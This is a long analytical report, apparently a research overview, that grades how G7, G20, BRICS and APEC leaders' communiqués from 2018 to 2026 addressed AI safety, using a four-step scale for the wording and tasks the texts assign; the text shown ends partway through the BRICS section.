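# AI safety in leaders' summit communiqués, 2018 to 2026

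## What a leaders' communiqué is and how to grade what it says about AI safety

A leaders' communiqué is the text that heads of state or government agree on and issue at a summit. Its title may instead be declaration, statement or outlook. Artificial intelligence (AI) first appeared in the communiqués of the Group of Seven (G7), a group of wealthy democracies, in 2018. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counts 24 commitments on AI from that year's summit at Charlevoix, Canada, and none from any earlier G7 summit. A commitment is a sentence, or part of one, in which leaders promise a future action.

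AI safety, a narrower subject than AI, means preventing serious harm caused by misuse of AI systems, their malfunction or loss of human control over them. Leaders have sometimes given AI half a sentence and sometimes a long statement that assigns work to ministers, so comparing texts across years and groups requires a common measure. To build one, it helps to know who writes these texts and how far their stock phrases commit anyone.

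### The groups

The G7 consists of France, the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, Italy and Germany, and the European Union takes part through two of its presidents. The G7 has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2025). One member holds the presidency each year. That member hosts the summit, organises the ministerial meetings, pays for the group's work, decides which outsiders to invite and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, sets the agenda.

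The G20 is larger, with 19 states, the European Union and the African Union as members, according to dpa-AFX's *G20-Außenminister beenden Treffen*. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers, and leaders took it over during the financial crisis of 2008. Its members value its informality, which the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025) defines as the absence of a charter, a treaty or a permanent secretariat. They decide by consensus, and their commitments are not legally binding, as Koch (2016) notes in *Connecting G20 Summitry with Citizenry*. The past, present and next presidencies form a "troika" that is meant to carry work from one year to the next. The host can even exclude a member. Kynast reports in *G20-Treffen* that the United States, which holds the presidency in 2026, has barred South Africa from all of that year's meetings.

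BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since admitted other countries, including Indonesia and Iran. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* treats it as the same kind of body as the G7 and G20, which states use to manage continuing business without a headquarters. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 members around the Pacific. It has a small secretariat in Singapore, but its members' commitments are voluntary. Both groups hold a yearly leaders' meeting with a changing host. The November 2026 APEC meeting was China's to host, in Shenzhen.

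A separate series of summits deals with AI alone. The United Kingdom held the first, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. These meetings have no fixed membership, and a country that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it without stopping others from doing so. According to Kirton, the United States and the United Kingdom rejected a statement in Paris in February 2025 that the European Union, the African Union and 62 countries accepted. In the G7 or the G20, an objection from either country would normally have forced the drafters to revise the text.

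### From first draft to agreed text

Each leader has a sherpa, the official who negotiates the communiqué on the leader's behalf. In France, the president's diplomatic adviser traditionally does this for both the G7 and the G20. According to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview*, working groups and ministers develop possible commitments, and the sherpas and their deputies then do most of the bargaining. The G7 has no staff of its own, but France planned seven ministerial tracks and almost 60 working groups for its 2026 presidency.

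*The G20*, by the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), explains that the presidency writes the first drafts and that negotiation runs through the year. A subject can therefore be cut from a communiqué months before any leader reads it. Sherpas held their second drafting session for the G20's December 2026 declaration at the end of June. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reports from two unnamed delegation members that the American hosts used the session to press for cuts to the language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender.

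Leaders do sometimes write the text themselves. Boehm (2019) recalls them arguing animatedly at Charlevoix with their sherpas beside them. A year later at Biarritz, in France, President Macron started the final declaration from a blank sheet and wrote it with his fellow leaders in a closing session of a little over an hour, according to Agence Europe's *A final declaration developed in an innovative way*. That declaration was separate from the summit's thematic texts, one of which contains the AI passage used as an example below.

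Ministers take instructions from the leaders and prepare material for them. In September 2023 the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) "to be presented to G7 Leaders". The leaders had asked for that work in May. A safety paragraph in a ministers' text counts as a leaders' text only when the leaders adopt it.

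Consensus usually means that no member objects, but a host can use the word more loosely. Envoys agreed on the G20's Johannesburg declaration of November 2025 the day before the summit, without the United States, which was boycotting the meeting, according to Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input*. Argentina did not join the declaration but did not object to the others adopting it, according to Dawn's *South Africa terms G20 summit ‘win for multilateralism’* (2025). A White House official called the process "shameful", but South Africa described the result as consensus.

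When agreement fails, the host can issue a chair's statement, which it writes alone and which binds no other participant. The G20 foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta ended with one on 31 October 2026, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*. The newspaper credits that article to an automated newsroom system, so it is weaker evidence than a reporter's account, but dpa-AFX had also written that nobody expected a joint statement. A chair's statement is not always a sign of failure. Hosts of the G8 (the G7 with Russia) summarised the discussion themselves every year from 2002 to 2006, and Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*, knew of no chair's statement up to then that had resulted from a breakdown at the summit itself. The G20 Research Group lists both a declaration and a chair's statement for several G20 ministerial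 meetings in 2024.

Canada handled disagreement differently at Kananaskis in 2025. The Japan Times (2025) reported before the summit that Canada was seeking separate joint statements on subjects where the seven could agree, rather than a single communiqué. One of the statements was on AI. The summit also produced a chair's summary. Kirton describes it as "agreed" and counts its commitments with the rest, so you can't tell from a document's title alone who endorsed it.

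The Miami summit of 14 and 15 December 2026 could end in any of these ways. On 4 December, Базанов and Костина (2026) reported in *Заключить контакт*, an article in the Russian daily Izvestia, that the declaration was still in dispute, mainly over American demands on trade rules.

### What the verbs signal

Drafters bargain over verbs because verbs determine how much anyone has to do. The G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019) uses the table's weaker verbs within eight paragraphs, and the stronger ones come from Kirton's list of AI commitments. The table's ranking is an interpretation of how those texts use the verbs.

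| Wording | Example | What the leaders take on |
|---|---|---|
| "were informed", "take note of" | Biarritz 2019, on the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism against foreign interference | Nothing; they register that the work exists |
| "recognize", "acknowledge" | Biarritz 2019, on the Global Partnership on AI | They accept a fact or a need, without endorsing a remedy |
| "welcome" | Biarritz 2019, on the OECD's offer to support work on AI | Approval of something that others do |
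| "intend to", "plan to", "seek to" | Kananaskis 2025, on a blueprint for AI adoption by small firms | An aim, with room to retreat |
| "we will", "commit to" | Charlevoix 2018, on initiatives that promote safety and transparency | A promise about their own governments' conduct |
| "ask", "task", "instruct" ministers | Hiroshima 2023, on a process for generative AI | An order to people who must answer for it |

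A weak verb can be a sign of disagreement among the leaders. At Biarritz, they did no more than "acknowledge" the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative, even though Canada and France had proposed it and France was the host. At least one delegation was probably unwilling to go further.

A strong verb can also introduce a weak promise. At Charlevoix the leaders "commit to" a list of items that begin with "promote", "encourage", "support" and "facilitate", and a government can claim to have done any of those. Orders to ministers also vary in whether they set a deadline. In 2025 the leaders tasked ministers with a workplan on AI and energy "before the end of this year", but set no date when they told ministers to explore investment in AI for the public sector.

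### Safe, secure, responsible, trustworthy

Leaders seldom write "AI safety". Instead, they use strings of adjectives that mean different things. "Secure" AI mainly means AI that resists attack, theft or tampering. "Responsible" AI concerns the conduct of the people who build and deploy it; the Biarritz leaders grounded it in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth. "Trustworthy" is the broadest of these words and can cover privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability as well as safety. A system can be well defended against hackers and protect personal data, and still help someone make a weapon.

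The G7's standard phrase for describing AI has changed. In October 2023 the leaders of the G7 (2023) wrote of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and the Apulia communiqué of 2024 kept all three words. At Kananaskis in 2025 the phrase became "secure, responsible, and trustworthy", though "safe" still appeared in a reference to the previous year's action plan. G7 digital ministers used the same three adjectives in 2026 under the French presidency, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. A reader who treats all four adjectives as synonyms will find steady attention from 2023 to 2026 and miss that "safe" was dropped from the standard phrase.

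The Charlevoix summit shows how much the count depends on the definition. Kirton classes 21 of its 24 AI commitments, or 88%, as dealing with risks. Of the 23 that he prints from the summit's statement on AI, three contain the word "safety". His category must be broad, because four of the printed commitments concern skills and retraining, and at least one of them has to be in the category if only three of the 24 are outside it. Job losses are a real risk of AI, but they are not an accident or a misuse.

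Searching only for the word "safety" would lead to the opposite mistake. In one Charlevoix item, the leaders promise guidance on "human intervention in AI decision-making processes", which bears directly on human control but doesn't include the word. Another item lists safety with accountability, liability and gender bias, where it carries little weight. The grade must therefore depend on the harm a passage addresses, whatever label the drafters chose.

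### A four-step scale

With the subject fixed, a communiqué falls on one of four steps.

1. Absent: the leaders write nothing about preventing serious harm from AI, even if they write about AI at length.
2. Passing mention: a phrase or sentence on AI safety asks nobody to do anything. A lone promise that assigns the work to no one belongs here too.
3. Section of its own: the leaders give AI safety a paragraph, a heading or a separate statement.
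4. Section with a dedicated mechanism: the leaders also give a named body or process a task, with a deadline or a duty to report back.

A passage should be graded on its form only if its subject is AI safety. The 2025 AI and energy workplan includes an order, an assignee and a date, but it scores zero because it concerns electricity and data centres. A chair's statement should be graded separately from the communiqués because it shows only what the host was willing to write. The scale does not measure whether governments did anything afterwards.

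A high grade in one year may reflect one host's enthusiasm, so a separate test is whether the treatment is sustained, meaning that it recurs at successive summits under different hosts. This standard is hard to meet because hosting rotates. Twenty of the 21 G20 members answered the survey behind the South African G20 Presidency's review, and a majority named weak continuity from year to year as one reason for the group's declining effectiveness. Some members proposed a stronger troika, but many warned that it must leave each presidency free to set its own agenda.

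### Two passages graded

At Biarritz, the leaders made a single commitment on AI. They promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", to share research results and best practices regularly, and to bring international AI initiatives together. The G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) assesses this same sentence. The commitment opens with a strong "We will", but it only binds the leaders to keep exploring. It assigns the work to nobody and sets no deadline, since "on a regular basis" gives only a frequency. It doesn't mention misuse, malfunction or loss of control, and the word "safety" appears nowhere in the leaders' document, so the grade is "absent".

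A broader definition would change that grade. The paragraph before the commitment mentions AI's uneven effects on the economy, privacy and data protection, and its implications for democracy. If the subject were "AI risks", that paragraph and the one containing the commitment could count as a section of their own, which would be graded two steps higher. Australia, Chile, India and South Africa issued the strategy with the G7 countries, so it is not only a G7 position.

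At Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 leaders wrote that they "task relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process". The passage also specifies a G7 working group to do the work, two partner organisations and an end-of-year deadline. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reprints it in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting on Hiroshima AI* (2023). In form, this is clearly the fourth step.

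It is less certain that the Hiroshima mandate was about safety. It called for "discussions on generative AI", and the suggested topics that RTÉ quoted begin with governance, copyright and transparency, none of which is safety in the narrow sense. But the leaders had just called for a stocktaking of the technology's "opportunities and challenges", and their ministers took that to include its priority risks. In a further statement on 30 October, the leaders of the G7 (2023) instructed ministers to speed up the process and linked it to safe systems and reducing risk. Hiroshima therefore gets the fourth step, with a note that the safety content is clearer in the follow-up than in the original mandate.

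On the test of sustained treatment, the Biarritz summit left nothing for later summits to carry forward. The Hiroshima process reappears under Italy's presidency in 2024 and Canada's in 2025, but by 2025 leaders cited it mainly to build business and consumer trust in adopting AI. A recurring name is weak evidence of sustained attention to safety if its purpose has changed.

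## The G7 texts, 2018 to 2026

G7 leaders have twice given ministers a deadline for work on the risks of advanced AI, both times in 2023. Since then, they have set only one deadline for work that touches on AI safety, and that work concerns children online. The table shows each text's grade on the four-step scale and the earlier work on AI that the leaders cited.

| Text | Grade | Who gets a task on AI safety, and by when | Earlier AI work cited |
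|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Passing mention | Nobody | Ministers' declarations of 2017 and 2018 |
| Biarritz to Elmau, 2019 to 2022 | Absent | Nobody | The Global Partnership on AI, in 2019 and 2021 |
| Hiroshima, May 2023 | Section with a dedicated mechanism | Ministers, through a working group, by the end of 2023 | The Global Partnership on AI, as a partner |
| Leaders' statement, October 2023 | Section with a dedicated mechanism | Ministers, by the end of 2023 | The Hiroshima process |
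| Apulia, 2024 | Section of its own | The members' AI institutes, no date | The Hiroshima code of conduct |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Passing mention | Nobody | The Hiroshima process; Apulia's promises on jobs and small firms |
| Evian, 2026 | Section of its own | Finance ministers, central banks and a cyber expert group, no date | None from an earlier summit |

### Charlevoix and the quiet years

The first leaders' text on AI, the G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, has a short preamble and 12 numbered commitments. Kirton counts 23 because he splits some of them. Three commitments mention safety, each alongside other concerns. One mentions it near the end of a passage on privacy, another in a list of problems that also includes "potential misuse", and another after stereotypes and gender equality.

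The leaders asked no minister or organisation to act on safety, and they set no date. They cited two earlier ministerial declarations, from Turin in 2017 and Montreal in 2018. The whole document is about AI, but it covers AI's place in the economy and society, so the grade is a passing mention. Business use of AI was already prominent. "Commercial adoption" appears in the first commitment, and the seventh is to promote AI in small and medium-sized companies. The tenth is to encourage voluntary codes of conduct for digital security, the kind of instrument the G7 chose for advanced AI five years later.

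After Biarritz, AI nearly vanished from the leaders' texts. In 2020 they met online during the Covid-19 pandemic and issued only 795 words (Kirton, 2026, *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance*), which left little room for other subjects. At Cornwall, in the United Kingdom, in 2021 they made one promise on AI, to "rally all partners" around an "open and human centric approach". They also said they would build on the Global Partnership on AI, which they had only acknowledged at Biarritz, and looked forward to its meeting in Paris that November. The passage links Cornwall to the Canadian and French presidencies of 2018 and 2019, but it doesn't mention safety.

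At Elmau, Germany, in 2022, the leaders issued more than 19,000 words and 545 commitments. Kirton found no commitments on AI, and lack of space doesn't explain their absence. His count covers only commitments, so it would miss a sentence that merely described a risk. The grade of "absent" for 2020 and 2022 rests on that count, so it is a little less certain than the grade for Biarritz.

### Hiroshima and its code of conduct

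The leaders took up AI again in the Hiroshima communiqué of 20 May (G7, 2023). They began with familiar aims: international discussion of AI governance, technical standards, and tools for "trustworthy AI". They then turned to generative AI and ordered ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI process.

As Kirton prints the order, the leaders set an end-of-year deadline for "discussions on generative AI" but did not ask for a report. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *G7 summit calls for international AI standards* nevertheless said that officials had to report back by the end of 2023. Ministers could have met the order's terms without discussing any dangerous capabilities.

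Instead, the process led to two documents on advanced AI, which G7 leaders welcomed in a statement issued between summits on 30 October 2023. This time they wrote of a "need to manage risks" and to protect individuals, society, the rule of law and democratic values. They gave ministers until the end of the year to complete a Comprehensive Policy Framework in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and to write a work plan for advancing the process. They cited their ministers' statement of 7 September and looked ahead to the British AI Safety Summit, which opened on 1 November. The October statement meets every condition of the fourth step.

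The first of the two documents, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, builds on the OECD's earlier AI principles and describes itself as a "living document". It covers companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups that develop or use the most advanced systems, including foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many purposes).

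The second, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, turns the principles into voluntary guidance for developers, who should apply it according to the level of risk. It contains 11 actions, summarised in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. Developers should identify risks, watch for vulnerabilities after release, protect their systems with security controls and carry out safety research, all of which bear directly on serious harm. Other actions concern labelling AI-generated content, technical standards and using AI on global problems.

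This text goes into more detail on safety than any other graded here, but the leaders committed to little in it. They "welcome" the code and "call on" developers to commit to it. If a company declines, neither it nor its government has broken a promise. The leaders also wanted the G7 to review and update both documents "as necessary", but set no date.

The finished G7 framework has four parts: an analysis of the priority risks, challenges and opportunities of generative AI; a set of guiding principles for everyone involved with AI; the code for developers; and joint projects. A scholarly article, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, cites a ministers' statement of 1 December 2023 for these elements, so the ministers appear to have finished a month before the deadline.

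### Apulia carries the process forward

In 2024 the leaders met in Apulia, Italy, and issued a single communiqué of almost 20,000 words, in which AI shared a section with science, technology and innovation. They promised to take "a risk-based approach" to coordinating their rules and to build on the results of that year's AI summit in Seoul. They also promised that their "institutes and offices focused on AI" would coordinate more closely to reach a shared understanding of risk management. These presumably included the AI safety institutes that the United Kingdom and the United States had at the time, although the leaders left the word "safety" out of the phrase.

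Under Italy's presidency, the G7 leaders built on the Hiroshima code, a project begun under Japan. They promised to develop a "brand", in effect a label, for organisations that voluntarily apply the code and take part in its planned reporting framework.

The leaders gave ministers only one order, which was for labour ministers to write an action plan on AI at work. They also encouraged competition authorities to monitor the AI industry. Neither request concerns AI safety. The leaders came closer in a sentence endorsing "responsible innovation" in biotechnology, including where the field converges with AI, but they did not name the harm they had in mind.

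The Apulia communiqué receives the grade "a section of its own". It falls short of the fourth step because the institutes, though identifiable bodies with work to do, had neither a deadline nor a duty to report back.

### Kananaskis turns to adoption

A year later, the leaders of the G7 (2025) issued a separate statement on AI, titled "AI for Prosperity", with an annex on adoption by business. Its commitments fall under four headings: AI in public services, AI in small firms, energy, and partnerships with developing countries. Canada launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge" to find ways to overcome the obstacles governments face in using AI, and the leaders set up a network of government experts to help. The leaders gave ministers the two tasks on public investment and energy described earlier, but did not assign anyone a task on safety.

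The grade is a passing mention, because little of the text concerns serious harm. In the opening paragraph the leaders call for AI that "mitigates negative externalities", an economist's term for harms to third parties. They use the term again for AI's demands on electricity grids. "Misuse" does not occur, and "risks" occurs once, in a sentence about developing countries' fear of disruption and of exclusion from the technology.

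At Kananaskis, the leaders referred back to earlier summits selectively. From Apulia they kept the promises on small firms and decent work, and the labour action plan, but left out the coordination between AI institutes, the risk-based approach and the Seoul summit. A reader who checked only whether Kananaskis cited Apulia would miss that the safety half of the earlier text had been dropped.

The leaders cited the Hiroshima process as a way to build trust in AI, and planned to align further work with it and raise awareness of its reporting framework. But the 2023 code was for developers of the most advanced systems, while in 2025 the leaders promised a toolkit for "AI deployers" and "concrete tools" for small firms. A small firm can prefer a supplier that follows the code, but it can hardly test whether a frontier model would help someone build a weapon.

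### Was Kananaskis a missed chance?

In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025), analysts at the research institute RAND Europe, found the governance of leading AI models "mostly absent" from the summit's discussions. They thought the omission notable because the G7 had pioneered voluntary guidelines for the companies that build these models. They argued that advanced models create dangers that no member can manage alone. A thief could copy a model's weights (the numerical values that store what it has learned), an attacker could use a model to develop chemical or biological weapons, and developers could lose control of a system.

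Shamir and Khullar also thought the G7 was well placed to act, because its members control much of the AI supply chain and already cooperate on security. They proposed joint research on evaluating dangerous capabilities, company disclosure procedures building on the Hiroshima code, shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks, and joint work on export controls. They thought governments could do all of this without losing their competitive advantage.

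Their article also qualifies the complaint by noting that Canada and the United Kingdom reached a bilateral agreement around the summit that included a partnership between their AI safety bodies. Some cooperation on safety therefore continued, but outside the text that all seven countries endorsed.

Kirton reads the same statement favourably. He presents the shift from AI's risks to its "present and potential rewards" as deliberate, and treats President Trump's being "fully on board" as a sign of Canadian leadership. The leaders make their own case for adoption in the statement. They describe small firms as the backbone of their economies, want better public services, and argue that customers need assurance before they will trust AI. From that point of view, applying the Hiroshima principles in ordinary businesses is the natural next stage of the process. Kirton wrote his paper for a discussion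 of AI adoption that Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services, helped to organise. His audience therefore already had an interest in adoption, though that does not make him wrong.

Critics and defenders mostly disagree about how a summit should use a limited text. On AI safety specifically, the wording supports the critics. The leaders kept the name of the Hiroshima process and its reporting framework, but added no work on misuse or loss of control. The defenders are right that AI adoption was a legitimate subject and had been on the G7's agenda since Charlevoix. The text therefore differs more from October 2023 than from 2018, when safety was also a minor item among economic and social aims.

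### Evian: frontier AI in a statement on growth

The G7 leaders issued no separate text on AI at their June 2026 summit in Evian, France. The passages relevant to AI safety are in their texts on growth and on the safety of minors online. Kirton lists seven other documents from the summit, on critical minerals, international partnerships, drug trafficking, Ebola, geopolitical issues, cancer and migrant smuggling. The host added no chair's summary.

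The G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* has one paragraph on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Citing the "rapid advancement" of these models, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and potential risks with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They ask the G7 cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and they encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to existing G7 groups. The same paragraph then covers quantum technology.

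*At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, Reuters, 2026) described the finance request as a task to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. The leaders' wording is weaker because it requires a discussion but not an assessment. The leaders set no deadline for the ministers or the cyber group.

The paragraph belongs on the scale because an AI-assisted cyberattack is misuse. It is more than a passing mention, since the leaders ask named groups to act, but it stays on the third step because it sets no deadline and does not require anyone to report. A strict reader could object that safety shares the paragraph with jobs, productivity and quantum computing. But the leaders dealt more directly with frontier models here than at Kananaskis, where AI had a whole statement.

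Kirton overstates his case when he concludes that the leaders made no commitments on AI beyond the text on minors. This seems to come from his method, which classes every commitment in the growth statement as macroeconomic. His colleague Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes the request to the cyber group as evidence of cooperation on AI. Kirton's claim that the leaders did not reaffirm their Kananaskis promises on AI is better supported. In the growth statement they mention Kananaskis only in connection with global economic imbalances, and they do not mention the Hiroshima process in either text.

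On 29 May the G7's digital ministers agreed on a declaration to prepare for the Evian summit, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). They acknowledged "certain risks" from AI, including misuse by malicious actors, and promised an "innovation-friendly approach" to them. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection* adds that the declaration covers cybersecurity and biological threats and reaffirms support for the Hiroshima process. Of that material, only the cyber risks have a clear counterpart in the leaders' growth statement.

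Secondary accounts can blur this difference between ministers and leaders. *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online*, the UK Government's press release on the ministers' agreement, credits "G7 leaders" with a vision on AI openness. The two Evian texts discussed here contain nothing on openness.

### AI in the text on children

The G7 leaders adopted the ministers' work on children. In their call for a safer digital space for minors, they recognise that conversational AI can undermine young people's well-being and safety. They want providers to switch on protective settings by default, with parental controls and age checks. They support efforts to help children tell real from synthetic content, and they commit to prohibiting child sexual abuse material, including deepfakes. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported the text.

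Unlike the growth statement, this document sets a date. The leaders ask ministers to meet regularly and to assess progress by the end of 2026. In form, this request would meet the fourth step, and some of the harms covered, such as AI-generated abuse images, are plainly serious misuse. But ministers are to assess all their principles for digital services, which also cover social media and age checks. The text therefore counts as a section on AI safety for one group of people, within a broader mechanism for online safety.

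Bitter reads one of its sentences too broadly. He writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to share data, carry out impartial evaluations and set common standards for assessing AI models. In the original, the leaders say that research and policy benefit from such things, and the stated purpose is to "objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". They also promise to support this research and evaluation, but this is not a plan to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

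### The lunch with company heads

On 17 June the leaders held a working lunch with the heads of AI companies, which Bitter describes as the first such session at a G7 summit. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, along with executives from companies in the other G7 countries. According to Newsday, the official theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence".

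Journalists were not in the room, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed some of the remarks. Altman called for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and help countries cooperate. Hassabis preferred an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the leaders not to "splinter" over the release of advanced AI. Stargardter also quotes Altman telling the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to companies like his. Neither the growth statement nor the text on minors proposes a forum or a standards body.

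The leaders also discussed who could use the strongest American models. Days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its most advanced systems, and the company had shut those systems off for everyone. In Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), three diplomatic sources described a possible way around the restriction, in which Washington would give selected "trusted partners" access to strengthen their cyber defences. The partners could be countries or companies, according to Stargardter.

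Supporters of the idea saw a lack of access as a danger in itself. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* explains that France feared attacks with such models, but also worried that allies without them could not protect their energy, water and health networks. Macron also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could cut it off at any moment. He thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist".

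The plan was still unsettled when the summit ended. Diplomats called the talks "delicate and evolving", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), and Macron expected progress in the following weeks. The phrase "trusted partners" appears in neither Evian text on AI. *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian*, by Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, nevertheless treated AI as a major topic of the summit, and the lunch suggests that it was. The written record gives little idea of how much attention the leaders gave the subject.

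### What the wording leaves open

In 2026, the leaders tasked finance ministers and left out the Hiroshima process, but close reading cannot establish why. The United States may have objected to the process, France may have preferred short texts on other subjects, or the sherpas may have thought that the ministers had covered it three weeks before. Only drafts or the negotiators' own accounts could distinguish between these explanations.

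It is equally hard to tell a text's effects from its wording. The leaders' appeal to developers in October 2023 is not evidence that any company changed how it tested its models. Even when leaders give a precise order, a second source is needed to confirm that it was carried out. The Kananaskis statement sets a deadline for the workplan on energy and AI, but the confirmation that ministers delivered it comes from the record of their meeting in Toronto in October 2025.

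## The G20, BRICS and APEC texts

The G20, BRICS and APEC have each carried a text on AI from one host to the next, but their leaders have not set any deadlines for work on AI safety. China and Russia belong to all three groups, and the United States belongs to the G20 and APEC. Washington and Beijing can therefore both agree to safety wording in a G20 or APEC text, which is not possible in a G7 text because China is not a member. The table uses the same four-step scale as before.

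| Text | Grade | Wording on safety | What else the leaders added |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 Osaka, 2019 | Section of its own | A principle on robustness, security and safety | Nine other principles |
| G20 New Delhi, 2023 | Passing mention | Safety in a list of conditions for responsible AI | Talks on international governance |
| G20 Rio, 2024 | Passing mention | Much the same list | A role for the United Nations; help for developing countries |
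| G20 Johannesburg, 2025 | Passing mention | Safety as a condition of wider use | An initiative on AI for Africa |
| BRICS Rio, 2025 | Passing mention | Risks and safety among the aims of AI governance | Sovereignty, development and access |
| BRICS New Delhi, 2026 | Passing mention | Safety beside security, inclusiveness and reliability | A promise to implement the Rio statement |
| APEC Gyeongju, 2025 | Passing mention at most | No task on safety | A programme that runs to 2030 |
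| APEC Shenzhen, 2026 | Passing mention | Malicious misuse of "digital and emerging technologies" | Follow-up work on jobs |

### The G20 borrows its principles

In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, the G20 leaders annexed a set of AI principles to their Osaka declaration. They called the principles non-binding and said they had drawn them from a recommendation adopted weeks earlier by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa are not OECD members, so the annex gave the OECD's wording the backing of governments that had no vote on it.

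The annex contains ten principles, five for the people and organisations that develop or operate AI and five for governments. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should work properly throughout their lives, including under foreseeable misuse, and should not pose unreasonable safety risks. Developers and operators should also make a system's data and decisions traceable and manage its risks at every stage. Under a separate principle on human-centred values, they should put safeguards in place, such as the capacity for a person to make the final decision.

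These principles deal with malfunction and misuse directly and touch on human control, so the Osaka text reaches the third step. It goes no further because the safety principle applies to anyone who builds or runs an AI system, and the leaders gave no particular body a task or a date. The word "unreasonable" also leaves each company to judge how much risk is too much. In the declaration itself, the leaders justified their approach mainly by saying that AI needed public trust to fulfil its potential. The G7 leaders made a similar argument at Kananaskis six years later.

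### Does anything after Osaka add to it?

Under the Saudi and Italian presidencies in 2020 and 2021, the G20 referred briefly to the Osaka principles and collected examples of policies. The leaders addressed AI at greater length in New Delhi in September 2023, when they reaffirmed the principles and listed what responsible AI requires. The list includes safety, human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, privacy and several other subjects, most of which the leaders had already covered in Osaka. They added a promise to continue discussing international governance and a preference for regulation that encourages innovation while taking risks into account.

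The New Delhi paragraph looks thin given its timing. The seven G7 governments had ordered ministers to work on generative AI only four months before, yet all seven accepted a G20 paragraph that does not distinguish it from other AI. They may have preferred to keep that work in the G7, or failed to persuade the other G20 members.

In Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, the leaders reused much of the New Delhi passage. They now referred to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, the adjectives the G7 leaders had used a year earlier. Most of the new text concerned who benefits from AI and who has a say over it. The leaders recognised the United Nations' role in AI cooperation, wanted developing countries to have more influence, and called for help for those countries in building technical capacity. They also discussed how AI would affect workers.

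South Africa continued in that direction during its 2025 presidency. It set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation, and the Johannesburg declaration supports an AI for Africa initiative to expand skills, computing power and access to data on the continent. The declaration still treats safety as a condition of good AI but assigns nobody to work on it. Because the United States was absent, even a strong safety commitment would have lacked the support of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

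The later G20 texts repeat the Osaka text on safety in shorter form and go well beyond it on access. New Delhi and Rio are graded below the third step because the grades reflect what the leaders wrote in those years. Reaffirming the principles arguably brings the whole Osaka annex into each later text, which would raise both to the third step. However, referring to an old annex takes drafters little effort and does not show that anyone discussed its contents again.

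In May 2024 the OECD revised its recommendation, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The 2019 text had barely covered this loss of human control. When the G20 leaders reaffirmed their own principles in Rio six months later, they left the annex unchanged, so their safety text, copied from the OECD's 2019 version, lacks the addition. The American hosts have not yet shown whether the Miami declaration will mention the G20's safety text.

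### BRICS: a study group and a statement

President Xi Jinping of China told the BRICS summit in Johannesburg in August 2023 that members had agreed to launch an AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, a joint research body on communications technology. He set no date for the group to report. Xi wanted members to guard against risks together and to develop widely accepted governance frameworks and standards to make AI more secure, reliable and controllable. His remarks were closer to AI safety than much of what BRICS leaders have written since, but this report does not grade them because they were one leader's speech.

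The first separate leaders' text on AI came in July 2025, when Brazil hosted the BRICS summit. Near the top of their Rio declaration, the leaders "underline the significance" of adopting this statement alongside a framework on climate finance (BRICS, 2025). In the statement itself, they begin with development and call AI a "milestone opportunity" for a more equitable future. They want global governance to reduce potential risks and meet the needs of all countries, especially those of the Global South (roughly, the developing world).

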